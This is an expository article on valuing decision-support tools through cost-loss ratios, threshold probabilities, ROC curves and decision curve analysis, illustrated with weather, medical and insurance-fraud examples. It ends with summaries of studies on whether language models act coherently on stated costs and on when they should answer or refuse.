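In *Using value of information to guide evaluation of decision supports*, Braithwaite and Scotch (2013) apply the idea to tools for differential diagnosis, which suggest possible causes of a patient's symptoms. Researchers have usually judged these tools by whether they identify the diagnosis that experts consider correct. Braithwaite and Scotch argue for judging them by the illness and death they help prevent, minus the costs and harms of the tests they lead to.

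They describe a 64-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department with severe chest pain. Quick treatment makes a great difference if the cause is a heart attack or a tear in the aorta, but little if it is a panic attack or inflamed rib cartilage. They call a diagnosis "actionable" to the extent that treating the condition quickly is better than treating it late or not at all.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man has a 60% chance of inflamed cartilage and a 5% chance of a heart attack, and that quick treatment is worth $100 for the cartilage and $200,000 for the heart attack. The expected benefit of finding the problem quickly is then $60 for the cartilage and $10,000 for the heart attack. A tool that ranked the heart attack first would be more useful, even though it would be right far less often. Naming a harmless condition can still be valuable if it makes the dangerous ones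 much less likely.

The calculation has to include the drawbacks of testing. Braithwaite and Scotch criticise a 1997 method for giving no weight to the time, discomfort and complications that tests cause. Under that method most further tests had a value of zero, so there was never a point at which a doctor should stop testing. They argue for their own method but do not report a trial of a tool, and the method needs a value for each outcome, which is much harder to obtain than a list of correct diagnoses.

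What a person already knows also limits the value of advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI system's output on its own from its value when combined with the person's own information. Better benchmark scores are evidence of the output's value on its own, but an organisation that wants to advise its staff needs to know the combined value. A fraud detector that finds only forged receipts any experienced reviewer would notice could be quite valuable to an office with no reviewers, but worth nothing as advice to experienced reviewers.

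*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring this extra value by how much results could improve if someone combined the new information with the decisions people already make. The same method can measure what people could add to an AI system's predictions. Both papers measure what the best possible use of the information would achieve. This is an upper limit, because real people misread advice or give it the wrong weight.

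### Weather forecasts and the base rate

Meteorologists have a well-developed method for measuring forecasts against a default. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality (how well it matches the weather) from its value (the extra benefit to people who use it to make decisions). Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value".

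The method uses the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. A person can pay a cost *C* for protection against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if the bad weather comes. Always paying costs C on every occasion. Never paying costs bL on average, where b is the base rate of bad weather. Someone who knows only the base rate should choose the cheaper of these two policies, and that is the baseline. Someone with perfect forecasts would pay only when bad weather was coming, at an average cost of bC. The economic value of a forecast is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

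economic value = (baseline cost − cost with the forecast) / (baseline cost − cost with perfect forecasts).

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast no better than the base rate scores 0. People would do better to ignore a forecast that scores below 0.

In this example, a road authority can grit a road for $5,000 a night, and ice on an untreated road causes $40,000 of accidents and delays. The ratio of cost to loss, C/L, is 0.125, the figure Richardson cites for winter gritting. The other numbers are invented. Ice forms on 20% of nights, and the forecast catches 85% of icy nights and wrongly predicts ice on 10% of the others. The authority also looks after a road that leads to a hospital, and ice on that road causes $200,000 of harm.

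| Average cost per night | Ordinary road | Hospital road |
|---|---|---|
| Grit every night | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Never grit | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Follow the forecast | $2,450 | $7,250 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Economic value of the forecast** | **0.64** | **−0.56** |

On the ordinary road, an authority that follows the forecast grits on 25% of nights, which costs $1,250, and leaves ice untreated on 3% of nights, which costs $1,200. The forecast therefore has nearly two thirds of the value of a perfect one. On the hospital road, leaving ice untreated on the same 3% of nights costs $6,000, so the authority should ignore the forecast and grit every night.

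The score is highest when C/L equals the base rate, because the two default policies then cost the same and neither is hard to beat. At that point the score equals the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.75 for this forecast. A seller who quotes only this maximum leaves out the lower scores that apply to customers with other C/L ratios.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined a five-day yes-or-no forecast of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall. It had up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast for people with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3, and no value for those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Forecasts that give probabilities are useful to more people, because each person can decide how likely the bad weather must be before paying for protection. However, a poor choice of threshold can remove the benefit. Richardson's *Obtaining economic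 value from the EPS* describes temperature forecasts that give a person with a ratio of 0.1 40% of the value of a perfect forecast if they act when the probability reaches 10%, and no value if they wait until it passes 50%.

AI forecasts have the same limits. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests predictions of unusually warm weather one day ahead. A single forecast had value only for cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability, had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The wider range could matter to many users because the few published estimates of real ratios are mostly low, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards.

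Researchers often report the score for the best possible probability threshold. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), for example, tries every available threshold on its forecasts of extreme rain and keeps the highest value for each cost-loss ratio. A user who chooses a worse threshold will gain less than that value.

Zero on this scale represents deciding from the base rate alone, which is too weak a baseline for anyone who already has a decent forecast. *GenCast* (2023) compares an AI weather model with the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In its example of staging relief supplies before extreme heat, the AI model had 1.9 times the economic value of the ensemble at a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. A relief agency that already uses the ensemble would gain only the difference between the two. If the ensemble scored 0.30, for instance, the AI model would score 0.57, and switching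 would be worth 27% of what perfect forecasts would save.

A smaller model may be an even stronger alternative. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes a smaller AI model with a simpler training method that was competitive in economic value with FGN, another AI model, and better than the European ensemble for most variables. Anyone considering the larger model should count only the value it adds over the smaller one.

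### Five options for the claims office

The claims office has two default policies that need neither a reviewer nor a tool. Paying every claim costs an average of $100 per claim in missed frauds. Holding every claim costs $100 for each honest claim, and 95% of claims are honest, so the average is $95 per claim. The economic value below is zero at the cost of the cheaper default and reaches its perfect score at a cost of $0. It includes the cost of deciding as well as the cost of errors.

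| Option | Errors | Deciding | Total per claim | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold no claims | $100.00 | $0.00 | $100.00 | −0.05 |
| Hold every claim | $95.00 | $0.00 | $95.00 | 0.00 |
| Reviewer alone | $34.75 | $10.00 | $44.75 | 0.53 |
| Reviewer with tool | $22.60 | $8.50 | $31.10 | 0.67 |
| Tool alone | $29.50 | $0.50 | $30.00 | 0.68 |

At 10,000 claims a year, fixed costs add $8 per claim to the last two options, but both still cost less than the reviewer alone.

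The default policies look poor here partly because they cost nearly the same as each other, which is when a forecast or a tool can help most. If only 1% of claims were fraudulent, paying every claim unread would cost $20 per claim and using the reviewer alone would cost $20.95, so the office would already be spending more on finding fraud than it saved. The tool alone would cost $14.40 per claim before fixed costs and, at 13,000 claims a year, about $20.55 with them. An office that compared the tool only with its reviewer would buy it, even though paying every claim unread would cost less than either.

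Both defaults would probably cost more in practice than calculated here. If an office paid every claim, fraudsters would soon notice and the base rate of fraud would rise. If it held every claim, it would lose honest customers, and the $100 cost of holding a claim is based on most claims going through normally.

The tool alone and the reviewer with the tool are closer in value. The reviewer with the tool misses fewer frauds and holds fewer honest claims than the tool alone, so that arrangement is better by Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion, whatever the base rate and error costs. The better decisions save $6.90 per claim, but the reviewer's eight minutes cost $8.00. After fixed costs, the tool alone gains $67,500 a year over current practice, $11,000 more than the reviewer with the tool.

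The office may still have good reason to keep the reviewer. If a missed fraud cost $2,440 instead of $2,000, the two arrangements would cost the same, and few offices know that cost so precisely. The comparison also assumes that the reviewer spends eight minutes on every claim, including those that are almost certainly honest. Reviewing only the doubtful claims might cost less than either arrangement.

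## How unequal costs of false positives and false negatives change the verdict

At the claims office, a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as an honest claim wrongly held. That ratio determines how suspicious a claim must look before the office should hold it. It also determines whether the tool is worth having, because with the same error rates the tool would lose money if both errors cost equal amounts.

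### The threshold probability

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent. Holding it is a mistake if it is honest, so the expected error cost of holding it is (1 − p)H, where H is the error cost of a false positive. Paying it is a mistake if it is fraudulent, so the expected error cost of paying it is pM, where M is the error cost of a miss. Holding the claim is better if

pM > (1 − p)H.

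Dividing both sides by (1 − p)M gives

p / (1 − p) > H / M.

The left side is the odds of fraud. To turn odds into a probability, as Kohn (2009) reminds students in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, add the numerator to the denominator:

p > H / (H + M).

The right side is the threshold probability, above which acting is better than not acting. For the claims office it is $100 / $2,100, or 4.8%. A claim with a 10% chance of fraud is probably honest, but the office should still hold it, because paying it costs an average of $200 and holding it costs an average of $90.

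If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Elkan points out that standard machine-learning methods implicitly use this threshold because their designers built them to maximise accuracy. It is more than ten times too high for this office.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate it in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor with no further tests available should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. A false negative loses exactly B, so this is the same formula. Elkan derived it for machine learning in 2001 from a table of four costs.

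The threshold also shows when a test is pointless. In an example from the National Academies, a patient has a 98% probability of disease after an abnormal exercise test and a 76% probability after a normal one. A doctor whose threshold is below 76% would treat the patient either way.

In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions of the 1975 paper. The patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the treatment carries the same risk whether or not the patient is ill.

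Djulbegovic and colleagues call the model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but say that doctors have not used it widely because its thresholds often look implausible beside those doctors use in practice. One possible reason is double counting, which happens when the event that doctors hope to prevent also defines the disease. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a blood-thinning drug to prevent another. The drug is justified if the risk of another clot is above a threshold, which equals the drug's risk of harm divided by the share of clots it prevents. Suppose the drug causes major bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots (invented figures). If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad, it is 5%.

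The cost-loss ratio in weather forecasting is the same threshold in another form. Protection that costs C is wasted if the weather stays fine, so H = C. Going without it in bad weather means losing L instead of paying C, so M = L − C. The threshold H / (H + M) then equals C/L. For the ordinary road in the gritting example, C/L is 0.125, so the authority should grit it when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%.

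### Costs behind a threshold

A threshold p implies a cost ratio of M/H = (1 − p)/p. The 10% threshold of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, makes sense if missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as performing advanced surgery on a benign one. If the scores in Amsterdam's welfare system had been accurate probabilities, its threshold of 0.56 would have suited a city that considered a missed problem less serious than an unnecessary investigation.

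When error costs differ from case to case, the threshold should differ too. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8%, but a $50 purchase only if it exceeds 23%. A bank with a single threshold for all purchases would approve too many large frauds, refuse too many small honest purchases, or both.

### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

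A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a tool's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the tool flags nothing, to the top right, where it is so lenient that the tool flags everything.

The best point is the one with the lowest expected cost of errors per case, which at a base rate of b is

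b(1 − s)M + (1 − b)fH.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the sensitivity s by a small amount Δs and the false positive rate f by a small amount Δf. This saves bMΔs in misses and adds (1 − b)HΔf in false positives, so it is worth doing as long as

Δs / Δf > ((1 − b) / b) × (H / M).

The left side is the slope of the curve, which is usually steep at the strict end and flatter at the lenient end. A user should therefore lower the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right side. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this result to 1954 work on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. An appendix from the National Academies derives it by differentiating the total burden of errors and setting the derivative to zero.

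For the claims office, the best slope is (0.95 / 0.05) × ($100 / $2,000) = 0.95. The office should keep lowering the threshold as long as holding another 1% of honest claims catches at least another 0.95% of the frauds.

This rule and the threshold probability give the same point. Where the slope is 0.95, a score is 0.95 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. The odds of fraud before seeing the score are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 0.95 gives odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.8%.

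Suppose the office's tool, when it decides alone, has a stricter and a more lenient setting as well as the one it uses now:

| Setting | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Cost of errors per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 50% | $51.90 |
| Current | 10% | 80% | $29.50 |
| Lenient | 30% | 95% | $33.50 |

Moving from the strict setting to the current one raises sensitivity by 30 percentage points and the false positive rate by 8, a slope of 3.75, so the move is worthwhile. Moving from the current setting to the lenient one raises sensitivity by only 15 points and the false positive rate by 20, a slope of 0.75, so the office should keep the current setting.

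Swets and colleagues describe a similar choice in breast cancer screening. In their illustration, acting at a 5% probability of cancer catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while acting at 2% catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. If 5% of the women have cancer (an assumed base rate), the lower threshold catches 7.5 more cancers per 1,000 women and wrongly flags 285 more healthy women. The lower threshold is better if missing a cancer is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

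### Rare conditions and expensive misses

The formula for the best slope multiplies two ratios, which often have opposite effects on the threshold. A serious miss makes H/M small, which favours a lenient threshold, while a rare condition makes (1 − b)/b large, which favours a strict one.

Cracks in aircraft wings are rare but extremely expensive to miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed crack costs $100 million on average and grounding a sound aircraft costs $50,000. Inspectors should then ground an aircraft whenever the probability of a crack exceeds a threshold of about 0.05%, even though the aircraft is almost certainly sound. If one wing in 10,000 has a crack, the probability before the inspection is 0.01%. The inspection result must multiply the odds of a crack by about five to justify grounding, so the best slope is 5 and the setting should be fairly strict. If one wing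 in 1,000 had a crack, the best slope would be 0.5 and a lenient setting would be better.

In practice, inspectors may not share a threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical currents. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

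The base rate can matter as much as the costs. Swets and colleagues discuss early HIV tests, whose manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, whatever population those people came from. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If both errors cost the same, the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold falls from over 3,000 in the first group to about 1.2 in the second.

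One of these tests caught 95% of infections with a false positive rate of 17%, and another caught 92% with a rate of 5%. Among the low-risk donors, the first test is better only if a miss is over 13,000 times as bad as a false positive. That may be true for donated blood, because throwing away a pint does little harm and an infected pint could infect a patient. At the methadone clinics, a miss has to be only about five times as bad for the first test to be better.

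### How the verdict reverses

Giving the claims office's reviewer the tool lowers accuracy from 93.75% to 91.65% but still saves $13.65 per claim. The table below shows how much this saving depends on the error costs, M and H, when the error rates, reviewing time and fees stay the same. The first column of figures uses the original costs. In the second, both kinds of error cost $200. The third swaps the original costs, so a missed fraud costs $100 and holding an honest claim costs $2,000.

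| Cost per claim, before fixed costs | M = $2,000, H = $100 | M = $200, H = $200 | M = $100, H = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | $44.75 | $22.50 | $106.50 |
| Reviewer with tool | $31.10 | $25.20 | $161.25 |
| Tool alone | $30.00 | $21.50 | $191.50 |
| Pay every claim | $100.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Hold every claim | $95.00 | $190.00 | $1,900.00 |
| **Net value of giving the reviewer the tool** | **$13.65** | **−$2.70** | **−$54.75** |

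With equal costs, the reviewer's extra errors cost $4.20 per claim, which is more than the $1.50 saved on time and fees. With the costs swapped, the office should hold a claim only if it is more than 95% likely to be fraudulent, and the best slope is 380. A tool that caught 76% of frauds would have to hold fewer than one in 500 honest claims to be better than paying every claim.

The reversal doesn't require the costs to be equal. If holding an honest claim costs $100, the tool's net value to the reviewer is

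0.0075M − $2.85 + $1.50.

Before fixed costs, the tool breaks even when a missed fraud costs $180. Including fixed costs of $8 per claim raises the break-even point to about $1,247. An office that is unsure whether its average missed fraud costs $1,000 or $2,000 therefore doesn't know whether the reviewer should have the tool.

At a miss cost of $180 the office shouldn't employ the reviewer either, because paying every claim costs $9.00 and both arrangements with a reviewer cost $17.45. Comparing all five options, with fixed costs included and H still at $100, gives a different winner for each range of miss costs:

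| Cost of a missed fraud | Cheapest option at 10,000 claims a year |
|---|---|
| Below $421 | Pay every claim |
| $421 to $650 | Reviewer alone |
| $650 to $2,440 | Tool alone |
| $2,440 to $9,453 | Reviewer with tool |
| Above $9,453 | Hold every claim |

### Resetting a tool and choosing a tool

The last table keeps each arrangement at its current error rates, but an office whose costs change should also adjust its tool's setting. Ignoring this can make a good tool look bad. When both errors cost $200, the tool alone costs $21.50 per claim at its current setting. At the strict setting it costs $9.30, slightly less than paying every claim, although fixed costs would still make it a poor purchase.

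Changing the tool's setting can also change which option is best. If a missed fraud costs $3,000, the reviewer with the tool costs $46.60 per claim including fixed costs, and the tool alone costs $48.00 at its current setting. At the lenient setting, the tool alone costs $44.50. The reviewer might also do better with a different setting, so a fair comparison uses each arrangement's best setting.

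*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) separates the two problems by testing models with an inherited threshold, chosen for an earlier version of the model, and with a re-tuned one. If a model's probabilities are all too high but still rank the cases correctly, it does badly with the inherited threshold and recovers with the re-tuned one. No choice of threshold can correct a wrong ranking.

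*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which wrong probabilities cancel the benefit of the right threshold. A miss costs twice as much as a false positive, so patients should be treated if their risk exceeds one third. One group has a 40% risk. With accurate risk estimates, lowering the threshold from 50% to one third means this group is treated, which cuts the expected cost across all patients by 17.4%. An overconfident model puts the group's risk at 23%, so they go untreated at either threshold and lowering it saves nothing.

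Developers often allow for unequal costs by changing the mix of cases in the training data. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of cases without the condition by p / (1 − p) makes a method that acts at 50% match a threshold probability of p. For the claims office, this means keeping one honest claim in 20, or 475 honest claims alongside 500 frauds. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the original mix and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on some standard methods. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling the data, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs all produced points on the same ROC curve, so these methods change the balance between false positives and false negatives without making a tool better at telling cases apart.

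*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* compares tools' curves by drawing lines through points with equal expected cost. The formula above gives the slope of these lines, and the best tool is the one whose curve reaches the line closest to the top left. If two curves cross, one tool may be best when the slope is 5 and the other when it is 1/5. A tool whose curve lies below the outer boundary formed by the others is not the best choice at any costs of false positives and false negatives.

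A tool that improves the whole ROC curve can still be worth more at some cost ratios than at others. Swets and colleagues describe a statistical aid for reading mammograms that raised general radiologists' sensitivity from 67% to 80% at a false positive rate of 20%. Needle biopsies later made false positives less harmful, which favoured more lenient thresholds. Swets and colleagues warn that the aid may help less at those thresholds, because the curves with and without it are closer together.

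The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, but it doesn't account for costs or the base rate. In *Applicability Area*, Liu, Wei and Lehmann propose measuring the range of base rates and thresholds over which a model is better than treating everyone or no one. Of the 40 models they fitted to diabetes data, the one that ranked first by their measure ranked 23rd by AUC.

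Part of such a difference comes from the threshold settings. On kidney disease data, models with a perfect AUC had applicability areas from 0.553 to 0.810. A model with a perfect AUC makes no errors on the test data at one threshold or more, but the applicability area also counts its performance at thresholds that nobody would choose.

A tool with a fixed setting is useful only within a certain range of base rates. At the claims office's original error costs, the tool alone costs less than paying every claim if more than 0.65% of claims are fraudulent, and less than holding every claim if fewer than 18.3% are. Including fixed costs narrows the range to 1.15% to 16.6%.

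### Whether language models act on the costs they are given

A language model may estimate a probability well and still choose the wrong action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026). They turned records from 20 public datasets, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, into 200 short written cases. In one case, the model had to estimate the chance that a student who had passed none of the first-semester courses would drop out.

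Each model was first asked for a probability with no costs mentioned. In a new conversation, it was given the same evidence with two error costs and asked for a probability and an action. For the student, unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to help before a dropout cost 1,000, so the right threshold for offering support was a 9.1% chance of dropout. Five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision, such as buying insurance or placing a bet, produced 16,000 prompts.

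The six models were small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which organisations can run on their own computers. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just given. Costs should affect only the choice of action, but mentioning them also shifted the models' probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation.

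Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5% to 8% for the three best models. Yamin and colleagues then trained all six models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that followed from it. After training with step-by-step reasoning, the same three models contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time on the kinds of description used in training. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of description. When trained to answer directly, the models still chose wrongly in 16% to 43% of decisions whose payoffs had an unfamiliar structure.

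Another experiment replaced one or both error costs with irrelevant text. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the right response is to name whatever is missing and make no decision. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so at least 93% of the time.

These tests measure coherence, so a model could pass all of them and still give inaccurate probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also note that earlier studies found the largest models fairly, but not perfectly, coherent. An office that uses a small model can avoid much of the problem by asking it only for a probability, leaving the costs out of the prompt, and applying the threshold in ordinary software.

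### Similar accuracy, different value

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) compares 20 larger models on 15,000 questions, half of which lack the information needed to answer them. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. The penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Recommending a drug for a patient's tremor without a diagnosis loses 14.56 points, while guessing the body symmetry of an obscure species loses 0.91.

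Language models set these penalties by repeatedly picking the most and least serious of four possible failures. On 1,500 questions, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human judges, so the penalties are a reasonable guide to relative severity but don't measure actual harm.

Three models answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.82 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.76 for Qwen3.5 Plus and 0.75 for MiMo V2.5. The differences come from when each model refuses and how serious its errors are, which that accuracy figure doesn't measure. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 90% of the unanswerable questions, while MiMo V2.5 refused 82%.

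GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly, 75%, and scored 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered only 62% correctly but had the highest score, 0.82. It refused 92% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to answer helped on subjects where errors had minor consequences, and hurt more as the consequences became more serious.

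The reasoning behind the threshold probability also shows when a model should answer an answerable question. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer has a penalty of L, and a refusal has a penalty of R, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − R) / (1 + L). With R at 2, it should be at least 48% sure before answering if the penalty for an error is 4.77, and at least 81% sure if the penalty is 14.56.

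More reasoning did not reliably produce better choices. Lei and colleagues tested four models with and without extended reasoning. It raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points, but the models also answered more often when they should have refused. MiMo V2.5's accuracy rose from 60% to 74% while its score fell from 0.75 to 0.69. An instruction to answer only with enough information and confidence raised the scores of all four models tested with it, by 0.07 to 0.13.

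The ranking of the 20 models depends on the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. It changes little for penalties between 0.5 and 4 points, but substantially from 16 points upwards, where GPT-5.6 Sol moves up. The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. Few offices get as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones, and an office whose questions nearly all have answers would benefit more from GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and less from Gemini 3.6 Flash's caution.

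## Judging a tool when the cost ratio is uncertain

In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts. Twice a day he had forecast whether a tornado would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the totals:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
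| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Two months later, the scientist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%). *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) quotes an earlier letter to *Science*, signed only "G", which complained that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could get a high score this way.

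A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings but only 0.9% of his other forecasts, so the forecasts contained useful information. Whether people should have acted on the warnings depended on costs that nobody had measured.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published two better measures that November. One is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which was 0.523 for Finley. William Youden proposed it again in 1950 for medical tests, and many researchers now call it the Youden index. The other measure gives each hit a profit and each false alarm a loss:

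average profit = (profit × hits − loss × false alarms) / number of forecasts.

Murphy thinks this may have been the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

Never forecasting a tornado earns nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm costs $100 in lost work. If warning of a real tornado saves $200, Finley's forecasts lose $1,600 in total, or 57 cents per forecast, and people should ignore them. If it saves $1,000, the forecasts earn $20,800, or $7.42 each.

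Finley's forecasts break even when the benefit of a hit is 72 / 28, or about 2.6, times the harm of a false alarm. Warning every district every time would have caught the other 23 tornadoes but caused 2,680 more false alarms, so it is better than using the forecasts only if the ratio is above 2,680 / 23, or about 117. Anyone whose ratio was between 2.6 and 117 should have used the forecasts, and didn't need to know the ratio more precisely.

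### Net benefit

Peirce's formula needs a profit and a loss in the same unit, but few doctors would put a price on finding a cancer early. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, found a way to do without the prices. As Rousson and Zumbrunn explain in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011), the method divides Peirce's average profit by the profit per hit, which leaves only the ratio of loss to profit:

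net benefit = true positives / N − (loss / profit) × false positives / N.

The profit is M, because acting on a case that has the condition avoids a miss, and the loss is H. At the threshold probability p, the odds p / (1 − p) equal H / M, so they can replace the ratio:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p).

Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, call this substitution an important assumption. It works only if the threshold a doctor chooses reflects how they weigh the two errors against each other.

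*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example with 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Of these men, 25 have high-grade cancer, the kind that doctors want to find early. Doctors currently biopsy all 100. With a new marker, they would biopsy 72, which would spare 25 men an unnecessary procedure but miss three of the high-grade cancers.

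A urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one such cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer. The threshold is then 10%, and the odds are 1/9:

biopsy all men: 25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7%

biopsy by marker: 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4%.

The unit of net benefit is true positives per case. Using the marker is as good as finding 164 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies, and biopsying everyone is as good as finding 167, so this urologist should ignore the marker. A urologist willing to do 20 biopsies per cancer has a stronger reason to ignore it, since the figures are then 194 for the marker and 211 for biopsying everyone. But one who would do only five should use the marker, because its figure is then 95, compared with 62.5 for biopsying everyone.

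### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit at different thresholds. To draw one, an analyst picks a threshold, counts the true and false positives that would result from acting on every case at or above it, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this for other thresholds. The graph also includes the two default policies. Acting on no cases always has a net benefit of zero. The net benefit of acting on every case equals the base rate when the threshold is zero, and falls below zero once the threshold exceeds the base rate.

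At each threshold, the option with the highest curve is the best choice. Readers can ignore thresholds that no sensible person would use. Vickers and colleagues describe how a urologist might set the limits for high-grade prostate cancer. A threshold below 5% would mean a biopsy for almost every 70-year-old, and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Few patients with a risk above 20% would refuse a biopsy. The limits depend on what the test is meant to detect. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) suggests a range of 10% to 40% for prostate cancer in general.

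If two curves cross, each tool is better on one side of the crossing. The marker's curve crosses the curve for biopsying everyone at 3/28, or about 11%, where the three missed cancers are exactly as bad as the 25 unnecessary biopsies. This threshold is within the urologist's range, so the right choice depends on the patient or the doctor. A hypothetical statistical model in the same example has the highest curve at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so doctors who disagree about the threshold within that range can still agree to use the model.

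An organisation that must choose one tool for everybody only needs to know which side of the crossing its threshold is on. Choosing wrongly loses little if the threshold is close to the crossing. At a threshold of 10%, wrongly choosing the marker loses the equivalent of about 0.2 cancers per 100 men, while at 20%, wrongly choosing to biopsy everyone loses 3.25.

Decision curves can also show that an established tool is useless in a new place. Vickers and colleagues cite a British comparison of two models that predict heart disease. QRISK, developed on British patients, had a higher net benefit than the well-known Framingham model. Framingham's net benefit was zero or negative at one widely used threshold.

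### Net benefit at the claims office

The claims office's threshold is 4.8%, which is odds of 1/20. True positives are a share bs of all claims, and false positives are a share (1 − b)f, so the net benefits are

reviewer alone: 0.05 × 0.70 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0326

reviewer with tool: 0.05 × 0.85 − 0.95 × 0.08 × 1/20 = 0.0387.

The difference is 0.006075 before rounding, equivalent to catching about 61 more frauds per 10,000 claims without holding any more honest ones. Multiplying it by $2,000 gives $12.15 per claim, exactly the amount by which the tool cuts error costs, from $34.75 to $22.60. The two methods always agree because

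error cost per case = M × (b − net benefit).

The office could also express the tool's benefit in honest claims. One fraud counts as much as 20 honest claims, so the benefit equals holding 1,215 fewer honest claims a year while catching the same number of frauds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend this measure where the usual practice is to act on every case, because a tool is used there to avoid unnecessary action.

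The next table gives a few points from each option's decision curve, with error rates fixed at their current values. Paying every claim has a net benefit of zero throughout.

| Threshold (M/H) | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with tool | Tool alone | Hold every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (199) | 0.0348 | 0.0421 | 0.0395 | **0.0452** |
| 4.8% (20) | 0.0326 | **0.0387** | 0.0353 | 0.0025 |
| 10% (9) | 0.0297 | **0.0341** | 0.0294 | −0.0556 |
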